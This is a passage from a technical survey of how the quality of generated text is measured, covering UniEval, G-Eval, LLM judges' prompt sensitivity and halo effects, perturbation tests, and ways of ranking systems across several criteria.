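| Qwen3-14B as judge | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Phi-4-mini as judge | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The best judges, though many times larger than UniEval, were only slightly better at coherence and were slightly worse at fluency. UniEval is therefore still a reasonable choice for scoring many news summaries cheaply. The comparison doesn't cover the strongest current models, and it provides little evidence about longer texts or other languages, because UniEval was trained on short English texts.

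Small differences in this table may not be meaningful. UniEval's figures are averages of correlations within each article, and the other paper may have calculated its figures differently. Correlations also depend on the choice of raters, so *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares each judge's scores separately with SummEval's experts and its crowd workers. The fluency column is less reliable than the coherence column because of the ceiling effect in the fluency ratings.

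### Ranking systems without adding up the scores

With separate scores for each dimension, a developer may still have to choose one system. The common solution is a weighted sum, but the weights can decide the winner. Here is an invented example:

| System | Coherence | Fluency | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
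| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

System A scores higher if coherence gets more weight, and B scores higher if fluency does. C scores lower than both with any positive weights, because it is no better than either on any dimension and worse on at least one. A developer can therefore drop C without deciding which dimension matters more, but the choice between A and B depends on what the text is for.

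*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* extends this idea to systems whose quality varies from text to text. It also addresses the problem that ratings from 1 to 5 rank texts but don't show how far apart they are in quality. Suppose one system's two texts are both rated 3, and another's are rated 1 and 5. Both systems average 3, but the first is better than the second if a 3 is nearly as good as a 5, and worse if a 3 is nearly as bad as a 1.

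The method, called generalised stochastic dominance, considers every reasonable way of turning a text's scores into a single value u. A text that is at least as good on every criterion must never get a lower value. For metrics with meaningful distances, u must also respect the size of the differences. System S then dominates system S′ if its average value is at least as high for all such functions:

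E[u(S)] ≥ E[u(S′)] for every allowed u

The GSD-front is the set of systems that no other system strictly dominates. The method doesn't rank the systems within it. A permutation test, which reshuffles the scores many times, checks whether a system's place in the set could be due to chance.

The researchers tried the method on 50 prompts from Wikipedia and Wikinews. Each prompt had a human-written continuation and five from Qwen 2.5 7B, a 2024 language model, each generated with a different method of choosing words. Two of the researchers rated the quality of all 300 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. Their two sets of ratings and an automatic score called Q\*Text were the three criteria. The test placed the human text in the GSD-front at the 5% significance level. This means that none of the five methods was better than the human text across the board, but it doesn't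 mean that the human text was the best. The result was fragile because it held only if no more than one of the 50 prompts came from a different population than the rest.

The experiment still combined some scores. Q\*Text is a harmonic mean of scores for perplexity, diversity and coherence, with coherence meaning how well the text fits the prompt. A harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest value. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.25, while the ordinary average is 0.63. The two human ratings were also of overall quality. The same method could compare systems on grammaticality, redundancy, focus and coherence separately, but this experiment didn't test that.

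Another option is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a positive number called its worth and estimates these numbers from direct comparisons:

P(A beats B) = worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B)

If A has a worth of 3 and B has 1, A should win 75% of their comparisons. The model produces a complete ranking, but it would rank A above B even if A won every comparison on coherence and lost most of those on fluency. A newer method, union-free generic depth, works with partial rankings, so it can leave two systems unranked relative to each other when each is better in some respect.

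Text generation papers rarely evaluate several criteria jointly. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* reports that the share that did so fell from 10.2% in 2022 to 7.6% in 2024. In 88% of the 2024 papers, researchers reported several metrics separately, so readers had to weigh them against each other.

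## LLM judges that rate one dimension at a time

UniEval's second training stage used 30,000 summaries for each dimension. An LLM judge needs only instructions, because a large language model can apply a written definition to a text it has never seen. A typical prompt has five parts:

1. The task, such as rating one summary of a news article on one quality.
2. The name and definition of the criterion.
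3. The scale, usually 1 to 5, sometimes with a description of each level.
4. The text and, for some criteria, its source.
5. A form in which the judge enters the score, with or without a written assessment before it.

Each dimension gets its own prompt, so rating a text on four dimensions takes four calls to the model. Haldar and colleagues gave their judges the news article for coherence, consistency and relevance, but left it out for fluency, which depends only on the summary's sentences. The DUC assessors didn't need the source to judge coherence, and including it may lead an LLM judge to rate content instead of coherence.

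### G-Eval

In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) supplied the task and the definition of the criterion, and had the language model write the steps for the judge to follow. One step for coherence is to check whether the summary covers the article's main topic and key points. That is a test of relevance, so it blurs the definition of coherence. The coherence prompt that Haldar and colleagues used in 2026 still contains this step.

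Judges nearly always answer with a whole number, and often give the same number to most texts. G-Eval therefore weights each possible score s by the probability that the model assigns to it:

score = Σ s × P(s), over the scores 1 to 5

In the paper's example, a summary gets 2.59 for coherence. The invented probabilities for summary A below would produce that score:

| Summary | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Weighted score |
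|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.59 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 3.21 |

The judge's most probable answer is 3 for both summaries, so using only that answer would give them equal scores. The weighted scores show that the judge leans towards 2 for A and towards 4 for B.

GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for each score 20 times and used the share of answers giving each number as that number's probability. Sampling adds some random error. For summary A, an average of 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.18, so two such averages could easily differ by 0.2. The error matters little for an average over hundreds of texts, but it could change which of two versions of one text scores higher.

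The table shows G-Eval's Spearman correlations with the expert ratings in SummEval. The middle rows each leave out one part of the method:

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 |
| – without weighting by probability | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 |
| – without the steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 |
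| – without the description | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 |

GPT-4 was clearly better than UniEval on fluency but hardly better on coherence. The description (presumably the definition of the criterion) contributed more than the steps or the weighting. Weighting helped the weaker GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.359 to 0.440 on coherence and from 0.339 to 0.424 on fluency.

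G-Eval's advantage in dialogue is less certain. With GPT-4, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with ratings of naturalness and 0.61 with ratings of coherence. Liu and colleagues list UniEval's correlations as 0.33 and 0.46, but Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.51 and 0.61 on the same kinds of ratings. If the higher figures are right, G-Eval was no better than UniEval on coherence.

### Wording, scales and repeated runs

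The three papers on SummEval's fluency ratings that Chehbouni and colleagues compared used different definitions and different scales. One used 1 to 3, another tried both 1 to 5 and 1 to 100, and the third asked for either the better of two summaries or a score from 1 to 10. None had the judge score five summaries side by side, as the human raters did. Differences in their results could come from the prompts, so they can't be used to tell which model is the best judge. Even a precise definition may not make the results comparable, because Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which judges often relied on their own idea of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt.

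In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much trivial changes to a prompt affect judges' scores. They made three variants of each prompt, one with typing errors in five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Seven judges scored the same texts with the original prompt and each variant.

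Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the texts take the place of the students and the prompt versions take the place of the questions. The probability that a text of quality θ gets at least score k is:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The threshold bₖ is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring k or higher, and a is how sharply the prompt separates good texts from bad ones. Both can change with each version of the prompt, but the text's quality, θ, stays the same. Suppose θ is 0.5 and a is 2. If the threshold for a score of 4 is 0, the text has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typo in the prompt moves the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 27%.

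Choi and colleagues report two numbers for each judge and criterion. The first is a coefficient of variation. For each of four prompt versions, they measure how much θ varies among texts with the same score, then divide the standard deviation of the four results by their mean. They accept values up to 0.10. The second number, reliability, is the share of the variance in estimated θ that reflects differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They accept values of at least 0.70.

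The results for two SummEval criteria are:

| Judge | Fluency: variation | Fluency: reliability | Coherence: variation | Coherence: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
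| Llama 4 Scout | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.88 |

All the judges are reliable by this standard, but none has acceptable variation on both criteria. Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to the prompt. GPT-4o was less sensitive than its smaller version on fluency, but the smaller model was much steadier on coherence. A developer therefore has to test the particular combination of model and criterion.

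Both the coefficient of variation and reliability can fail to reveal serious faults. If a typing error lowered every score by exactly one point, texts that had equal scores would still have equal scores, and the coefficient of variation would be 0. A judge that rated length instead of the intended quality could also have high reliability, because θ comes from the judge's own scores.

Asking for reasoning before the score had mixed effects. On the Topical-Chat dialogue data, Choi and colleagues compared the original prompt, one with more detailed instructions, and one that had the detailed instructions and also asked for reasoning. Each cell gives the coefficient of variation for the three prompts in that order:

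| Judge | Naturalness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 / 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.20 / 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 / 0.10 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.18 / 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.23 / 0.13 / 0.06 | 0.17 / 0.21 / 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.49 / 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.25 / 0.14 / 0.06 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.33 / 0.44 / 0.09 | 0.33 / 0.25 / 0.53 |

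Detailed instructions usually helped. Reasoning made the scores from GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick steadier or left their stability unchanged, but it made Qwen3-30B's scores less steady and raised GPT-4o-mini's variation on naturalness from 0.21 to 0.47. These figures measure only stability, so they don't show whether reasoning made the scores more accurate.

Lengthening the naturalness scale from three points to five made the judges more reliable, but lengthening it to seven did not improve reliability further. Reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with three points, from 0.91 to 0.95 with five, and from 0.81 to 0.95 with seven. Part of the first increase is probably automatic, since a five-point score can carry more information.

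Judges can also give the same text different scores when the prompt hasn't changed, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Choi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0. Haldar and colleagues instead calculated the score from the model's probabilities, which involves no random choice. Averaging repeated scores also reduces the random error, but it doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too strict.

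### Strict scores for fluency

Haldar and colleagues found that two LLM judges, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, were much too strict about fluency. Both are open models with about 27 billion parameters. Each rated all 1,600 SummEval summaries on the four criteria. The researchers used SummEval's definitions in the prompts and added a description of each level from 1 to 5. They calculated G-Eval's weighted score and rounded it to a whole number.

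They also tested whether the judges' internal states predicted the experts' ratings better than the judges' scores did. The table gives Krippendorff's α with the experts' median rating on 320 summaries, first for the scores and then for predictions from the internal states:

| Criterion | Gemma 3: score | Gemma 3: internal states | Qwen 3.5: score | Qwen 3.5: internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
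| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The judges tended to put the summaries in the same order of fluency as the experts did. Over all 1,600 summaries, the Kendall correlation between the judges' unrounded fluency scores and the experts' ratings was 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen. So, as with SummEval's crowd workers, a negative α doesn't mean that the judges preferred badly written summaries. But the experts gave most summaries the top mark for fluency, while the judges usually gave lower scores. Gemma's rounded score matched the experts' median for only 13% of the summaries, and Qwen's for 25%.

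α can be negative even when a judge ranks the summaries in the right order. Suppose experts rate five summaries 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3, and a judge rates them 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2. Both put the last summary below the other four, but α is −0.26 in the version that uses squared differences between scores. The study used a version for ordered categories, which also penalises a judge for scoring consistently lower than the experts.

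Haldar and colleagues suspect that their rubric is part of the problem, because it penalises formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are in lower case. The summaries also have stray spaces before punctuation. Only a summary with no formatting problems could get a 5, and one of the judge's steps was to check for capitalisation issues.

This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. It used one prompt template throughout, so it couldn't measure the effect of the wording. One test would be to restore the capitals and spacing and have the judges score the summaries again. Another would be to keep the summaries as they are and tell the judges to ignore case. The wording probably isn't the only possible cause of the negative agreement, since the crowd workers also disagreed with the experts on fluency.

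### Predicting ratings from internal states

Haldar and colleagues recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gave a score. The hidden state is a list of more than 5,000 numbers, most of which help represent several unrelated concepts. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one, whose entries are called features and are mostly zero. Gemma had about 45 nonzero features per prompt out of 16,384, and Qwen had 100 out of 81,920.

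The researchers looked for features that were active unusually often on summaries with high or low expert ratings. They measured this with Cohen's h:

h = 2 × (arcsin √p − arcsin √π)

Here p is the share of highly rated summaries among those on which the feature is active, and π is their share among all training summaries. For fluency, π is 0.906. If a feature is active on 100 summaries and 70 of them are highly rated, h is −0.54, so the feature indicates poor fluency. The researchers kept features with an h above 0.2 or below −0.2 that also passed a significance test.

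This left 42 features for fluency in Gemma and 60 in Qwen. When the researchers shuffled the expert ratings, only about 4 to 6 features passed. They then trained a simple regression on 1,280 summaries to predict the expert rating from the selected features, and tested it on the other 320.

The regression had an unfair advantage over the judges because it learned from the training summaries how generously the experts scored. To measure this effect, the researchers fitted a similar regression using only the judge's probabilities for the scores 1 to 5. Agreement on fluency rose from −0.42 to 0.38 for Gemma and from −0.11 to 0.39 for Qwen. Learning the experts' scale therefore accounts for about 82% of the improvement for Gemma and 71% for Qwen. The remaining gaps, 0.18 and 0.21, are better evidence that the internal states hold information missing from the score.

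The predictions also don't seem to come from superficial properties of the text. A regression on 13 such properties, including sentence length, punctuation and the share of capital letters, reached at most 0.14 on any criterion and did no better than chance on fluency. However, summaries by the same system appear in both the training and test data, so the regression's predictions could partly reflect which system wrote a summary. Haldar and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, since features selected for one criterion predicted it better than features pooled from all four.

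The simplest remedy for a developer with an open model and some human ratings is to fit the judge's probabilities to those ratings. Using the internal states takes more work and doesn't explain what is wrong with a text. The published descriptions of Gemma's selected features mostly mention numbers, computer code and other unrelated subjects. The study also doesn't show that the judges use these features when scoring.

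### Telling the judge what not to penalise

A prompt can prevent some excessive strictness by listing what the judge should ignore. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, did this for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their fluency prompt tells it not to lower the score for:

- content that is off the subject or doesn't answer the request
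- false or implausible claims
- informal or plain style
- dense technical language
- deliberate formatting, such as headings and lists
- an abrupt ending, if the text was cut off

The score depends on how much the faults interfere with reading. A text with a few slips that a reader can ignore should usually get a 4, while a 3 requires problems that make the reader slow down or lose track of the meaning. Under this rule, a summary in lower case would probably get a 4 or 5 if its sentences were otherwise sound.

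The judge receives two texts and writes a short assessment of each before scoring them. It may score them as equal. Anand and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and ran every pair in both orders, in case the judge favoured the first text.

The prompt still doesn't isolate grammaticality. It counts disruptive repetition and disjointed flow between sentences as fluency faults, so a low score could reflect a problem that DUC would put under redundancy or coherence. To score grammaticality alone, a developer would have to remove those lines.

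To check the judge, Anand and colleagues had one human rater score 60 pairs of texts, using instructions that closely followed the judge's prompt. This avoids the mismatched definitions that Chehbouni and colleagues found. But the rater was one of the researchers, and a single person's scores can't show how often two people would have disagreed.

### Separate scores from a stronger judge

Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ELF*, used a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, to compare four small language models. Their own, ELF-B, starts from random noise and refines a whole text in steps. The judge rated 500 texts from each model from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them:

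| Model | Fluency | Non-repetition | Coherence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duo | 2.99 | 3.89 | 2.01 | 1.96 |
| MDLM | 2.82 | 3.83 | 1.98 | 1.94 |
| FLM | 2.34 | 3.38 | 1.90 | 1.91 |
| ELF-B | 3.43 | 2.40 | 2.05 | 1.97 |

The overall scores are almost equal, but ELF-B scores best for fluency and by far the worst for non-repetition. A developer who saw only the overall score would have no reason to work on repetition. The separate scores also help to interpret perplexity. Hu and colleagues report better perplexity for ELF than for earlier models, but repeated text is easy to predict, so repetition may account for some of that advantage.

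Hu and colleagues used the judge in place of human raters and reported no human scores for comparison. Their results show how a strong judge can separate the dimensions in practice, but not how accurate its scores are.

### Cost, repeatability and diagnosis compared with formulas

A repetition rate takes a fraction of a second to compute on an ordinary computer. GRUEN's masked-word score needs one pass through BERT for each word, but BERT has only about 110 million parameters, compared with 27 billion for Gemma 3 or Qwen 3.5. Haldar and colleagues reserved 314 hours of graphics processor time for their 12,800 judgments, or about 88 seconds each. Judging alone would take less time, because the total includes failed runs and feature extraction. Rating 500 texts on four dimensions takes 2,000 answers if the model's probabilities are available, but 40,000 if each rating uses 20 samples, as in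 G-Eval.

A formula gives the same score every time if the code and any models it uses stay the same. A judge's score also depends on the prompt and on access to the same version of the language model. OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model that Liu and colleagues used, so nobody can rerun that part of their experiment. A developer can avoid this problem by using an open model and keeping a copy.

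Formulas can also make it easier to find a fault. GRUEN's redundancy module can identify the two sentences that led to a penalty, whereas G-Eval's form has space only for a score. Anand and colleagues prompt the judge for an explanation, which may mention faults that no formula covers. But the explanation is generated text and may not give the real reason for the score, so the developer should check it against the passage.

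Each kind of metric can also be used to check the other. If ELF-B's low score for non-repetition comes from phrases that recur word for word, a repetition rate would confirm this with very little computation. If the rate is normal, the judge may have detected facts restated in new words, or it may be wrong, and someone would have to read a sample of the texts to find out.

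## Whether the dimensions can be measured separately

Separate scores for fluency, repetition and coherence are useful only if they measure different things. If spelling mistakes can lower a coherence score, a developer may waste time reordering sentences that were already in a good order. Measuring the dimensions separately depends on three claims:

1. The dimensions are different properties, so a text can be good on one and bad on another.
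2. Human raters can tell the dimensions apart.
3. A metric for one dimension responds to that dimension and not to the others.

### Systems with uneven ratings

Several systems in DUC 2006 were good on one dimension and bad on another. Here are four of them, with the average ratings that Dang published:

| Run | Grammaticality | Non-redundancy | Referential clarity | Focus | Structure and coherence |
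|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.38 | 4.50 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 1.16 |
| 26 | 3.86 | 4.58 | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.50 |
| 34 | 3.02 | 4.40 | 4.00 | 4.12 | 3.08 |
| 35 | 4.52 | 4.66 | 3.16 | 3.50 | 2.50 |

Run 11 came last for grammaticality by more than a point, but joint fifth of the 35 systems for non-redundancy. Run 34 was third for focus, although only three systems had lower ratings for grammaticality. Run 26, by contrast, had fairly grammatical sentences but almost no focus. Grammaticality, non-redundancy and focus are therefore different from one another.

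The ratings don't separate focus from referential clarity in the same way, since no system was among the best on one and the worst on the other. Focus and structure are easier to distinguish, because all 35 systems had a higher average for focus than for structure.

Two of the DUC questions can conflict. Replacing a repeated "Maria Lopez" with "she" reduces redundancy but may leave the reader unsure who "she" is.

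### Correlations among the ratings

Uneven systems show that the dimensions can differ, but some of them usually rise and fall together. Pitler and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlations between the average ratings of the 35 systems. An asterisk marks the statistically significant ones:

| | Non-redundancy | Referential clarity | Focus | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 0.38* | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.54* |
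| Non-redundancy | | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Referential clarity | | | 0.89* | 0.76* |
| Focus | | | | 0.80* |

The high correlations among referential clarity, focus and structure have at least three possible causes.

One possible reason that ratings for different qualities correlate is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a text affects the rating for each quality. For example, an assessor annoyed by unclear pronouns may also give a low rating for structure. Researchers could test for this by having different people rate each quality. If one person's focus ratings still correlate with another person's structure ratings, the cause isn't a single rater's impression, but it could still be a bias that all the raters share, such as being harsher on texts with obvious errors.

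Another possible cause is that some systems are better on every dimension. A team that works hard on its summariser may improve both the pronouns and the sentence order in its summaries. Comparing summaries by the same system would remove this effect.

The definitions may also overlap. A text can't easily build "from sentence to sentence" if the reader can't tell who the sentences are about. Xenouleas and colleagues found high correlations among the same three qualities in the 2005, 2006 and 2007 data, and favour this explanation. Researchers could test it by telling new raters to ignore unclear references when they judge structure. If the correlation fell, the old wording was probably part of the cause.

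The DUC ratings can't settle the question, because a single assessor gave all five ratings for each summary.

### How well SummEval's raters separated the criteria

SummEval is better suited to this question because three experts rated every summary. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, analysed the ratings with a multitrait-multimethod table, a tool from psychology. It compares each expert's ratings on each criterion with all the others. If the experts can tell two criteria apart, two experts rating the same criterion should agree more closely than one expert's ratings of the two criteria do. The values are Kendall correlations, apparently between system averages:

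| Ratings compared | Same expert | Different experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence with coherence | – | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Relevance with relevance | – | 0.72 to 0.79 |
| Fluency with fluency | – | 0.40 to 0.63 |
| Coherence with relevance | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.74 |
| Coherence with fluency | 0.21 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.60 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the experts may have partly rated the same thing under the names of coherence and relevance. In the table, the correlation between the two ratings averages 0.67 when both come from one expert and 0.65 when they come from different experts, so the halo effect of individual experts seems to add very little to the overlap. This evidence is imperfect because the experts had seen one another's scores before they revised their largest disagreements.

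It is less clear whether fluency can be measured separately. One expert's fluency ratings agreed better with the other two experts' relevance ratings (0.74 and 0.72) than with their fluency ratings (0.53 and 0.63). Most systems had nearly the same average fluency rating, so small disagreements could have changed their order.

The experts separated the criteria much better than the crowd workers did. Haldar and colleagues used Krippendorff's α to measure how closely the ratings for each pair of criteria agreed, and it averaged 0.05 for the experts and 0.45 for the crowd. The experts' figure exaggerates how independent the criteria are, because they rated consistency and fluency more leniently than coherence and relevance, and this difference in leniency lowers α. All four pairs that combine a lenient criterion with a strict one had a negative α, even though the systems' average expert scores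 on the two criteria were positively correlated.

### Metrics that predict the wrong dimension

If ratings for two dimensions are correlated, a metric can appear to measure one when it really measures the other. The entity grid may be an example. It was designed to measure structure, but it ordered the DUC 2007 systems more accurately by grammaticality (90.2%) than by structure (87.1%).

The correlation of 0.54 between the two ratings, which Pitler and colleagues give as the likely reason, probably explains only part of this. If the correlation was about as strong in 2007, even ranking the systems perfectly by structure would put only about 69% of system pairs in the right order for grammaticality. The program had learned separate weights for grammaticality from the 2006 ratings, so it may also have learned which patterns of entities were typical of systems that wrote grammatical sentences.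 On summaries written by people, the grid's accuracy for grammaticality was 45.8%, no better than guessing.

LLM judges can have the same problem. Xiao and colleagues found that G-Eval's coherence score, computed with GPT-4, had a Kendall correlation of 0.65 with experts' coherence ratings, but 0.75 with both their fluency ratings and their relevance ratings. The difference of 0.10 could be due to chance, since with 17 systems it amounts to only about seven of the 136 system pairs, but the score clearly wasn't specific to coherence.

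### Damaging one quality at a time

A perturbation test changes one thing in a text and checks which scores fall. It can show what a judge is reacting to, which correlations can't do because good texts tend to be good in several ways. Hu, Gao and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024).

They first collected definitions from about 300 papers and arranged 11 criteria in a tree. Readability, for instance, includes fluency, coherence and simplicity, and fluency includes grammaticality. They then designed 18 ways to damage a text, each aimed at one criterion. A spelling mistake should lower the scores for grammaticality and for the broader criteria that include it, but not for coherence.

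GPT-4 wrote 1,000 good texts, including summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data in tables. It then made damaged versions of them, guided by ten handmade examples of each kind of damage. The researchers checked a sample of the damaged versions. Forty annotators then judged which criteria each kind of damage should affect. When they were given detailed definitions, their answers matched the researchers' expectations up to 94.4% of the time.

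The judge, GPT-3.5, scored each text on one criterion at a time. The effect of a kind of damage is the average fall in score over the N texts:

effect = (1/N) × Σ (score of original − score of damaged version)

The table shows some of the results on a five-point scale:

| Damage | Grammaticality | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
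| Words in the wrong order | 3.36 | 2.97 | 1.74 | 1.32 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Unsuitable connectives | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Needless repetition | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 |

Misspellings lowered the coherence score by 1.16 points, while putting the sentences in the wrong order lowered it by only 0.15. Eleven of the other 17 kinds of damage affected the coherence score more than wrong sentence order did. Contradicting the source affected it most, and also lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, even though a false sentence can be grammatical.

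Some of these effects could be legitimate. A text with many misplaced words may be too garbled to follow, so a lower coherence score would be fair. Swapping sentences may also have done little damage in such short texts. In the published example, a three-sentence summary is still fairly easy to understand in reverse order. But neither point explains why a contradicted fact lowered the judge's grammar score.

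The results for repetition are partly due to the human annotators. The detailed definition of fluency listed duplication as something to consider, but both GPT-3.5 and the annotators mostly ignored it. The annotators said that repetition is common and easy to overlook.

Hu and colleagues also tried prompts with no criterion. GPT-3.5 was still sensitive to grammatical errors and contradictions, so both seem to affect how it rates any text.

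### Tests of later judges

On a fifth of the same data, the stronger GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at keeping the others unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically to evaluate text, did worst of the three at both.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis, which explains correlated scores through a few hidden factors, to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o of answers to user requests. A loading is the strength of the link between a score and a factor. Correctness, completeness and style had loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 on a single factor, while conciseness had −0.10. GPT-4o may have been rating general quality in all three scores, but better answers may also really be more correct, complete and well written.

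*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a more direct test that reversed the meaning of the criterion while keeping 1,000 health conversations and their answers the same. A judge that follows the criterion should then reverse its verdict. Gemma did so in only 16.8% of pairs and Llama in 32.2%. The criteria weren't about writing quality, but a judge that ignores a reversed criterion could easily confuse fluency with coherence.

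Newer judges separate the SummEval criteria to some extent. Haldar and colleagues found an average α between criteria of 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5, close to the experts' 0.05, and each criterion was linked to a partly different set of internal features. Despite the similar averages, the judges didn't group the criteria as the experts did. The α between coherence and fluency was 0.53 for Gemma and −0.17 for the experts.

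### Halo in essay scoring

Researchers have studied halo more carefully in essay scoring than in text generation. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, used 140 English essays, most of them by learners in Asia. They kept the 12 most consistent of 80 trained raters and combined their scores, adjusting for how strict each rater was.

The raters' overall scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.993 with their scores for complexity of language and 0.982 with their scores for logic. The raters had to give the overall score first, which may have encouraged a halo effect. GPT-4.1's complexity scores had a correlation of 0.848 with the human complexity scores, but its overall scores had a higher correlation with them, at 0.927. A judge's scores can therefore have a high correlation with human scores for a dimension even if the judge doesn't measure that dimension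 separately.

Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026) tested whether LLM judges show more halo than trained people do. The audit was pre-registered, so the hypotheses and analysis were fixed before the data were collected. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese essays, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English ones.

The audit measures halo, the influence of a judge's general impression of an essay on all of the essay's scores. It uses a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the criterion's difficulty and the judge's strictness. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. For example, if the model predicts a 3 for both grammar and organisation and the judge gives a 4 on each, both residuals are +1. If a judge's residuals for different criteria often rise and fall together, halo is probably affecting the scores.

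In the planned comparison, the residuals of the LLM judges had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.15 for human raters. But the judges had scored the Portuguese essays and the people had scored English ones, using different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the judges score two of the English sets on the same criteria as the human raters, and the result reversed:

| Essay set | LLM judges (median) | LLM judges (range) | Two human raters |
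|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This doesn't prove that people show more halo, because the estimates depend on which raters' scores are used to fit the model. The human raters' values were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model was fitted to human scores alone, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when it was fitted to the judges' scores as well. This is probably because the judges outnumbered the people, so the model's estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflected the judges' opinions. A person who liked an essay more than the judges did would then have positive residuals on every criterion, which looks like halo.

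Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and warns against comparing halo estimates from studies with different calibrations or scoring criteria. The second comparison was not pre-registered and was added only after the first result was known.

### Attempts to reduce the confusion

Prompting has helped only a little. Hu and colleagues told the judge to consider only the given criterion. They also had it list the relevant faults before scoring, check its own assessment against the criterion, or read the definitions of the other criteria. Some of these methods improved the results slightly, but none had a large effect across the tests. Longer definitions made the scores for different criteria somewhat less alike, but irrelevant damage to the text still lowered them.

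Scoring each criterion in a separate call is more promising. In Sunkavalli's test with six inexpensive judges, this lowered the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Part of the reduction may come from randomness, because separate calls have separate random errors, which makes the residuals less correlated. The GPT-3.5 judge that confused spelling with coherence was already scoring one criterion at a time, so separate calls are not enough on their own.

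A developer can also remove the overall level of quality from the scores and look only at the differences between dimensions. Bannò and colleagues do this by putting all the dimensions on the same scale and comparing each one with the text's own average:

Δᵢ = μ − zᵢ

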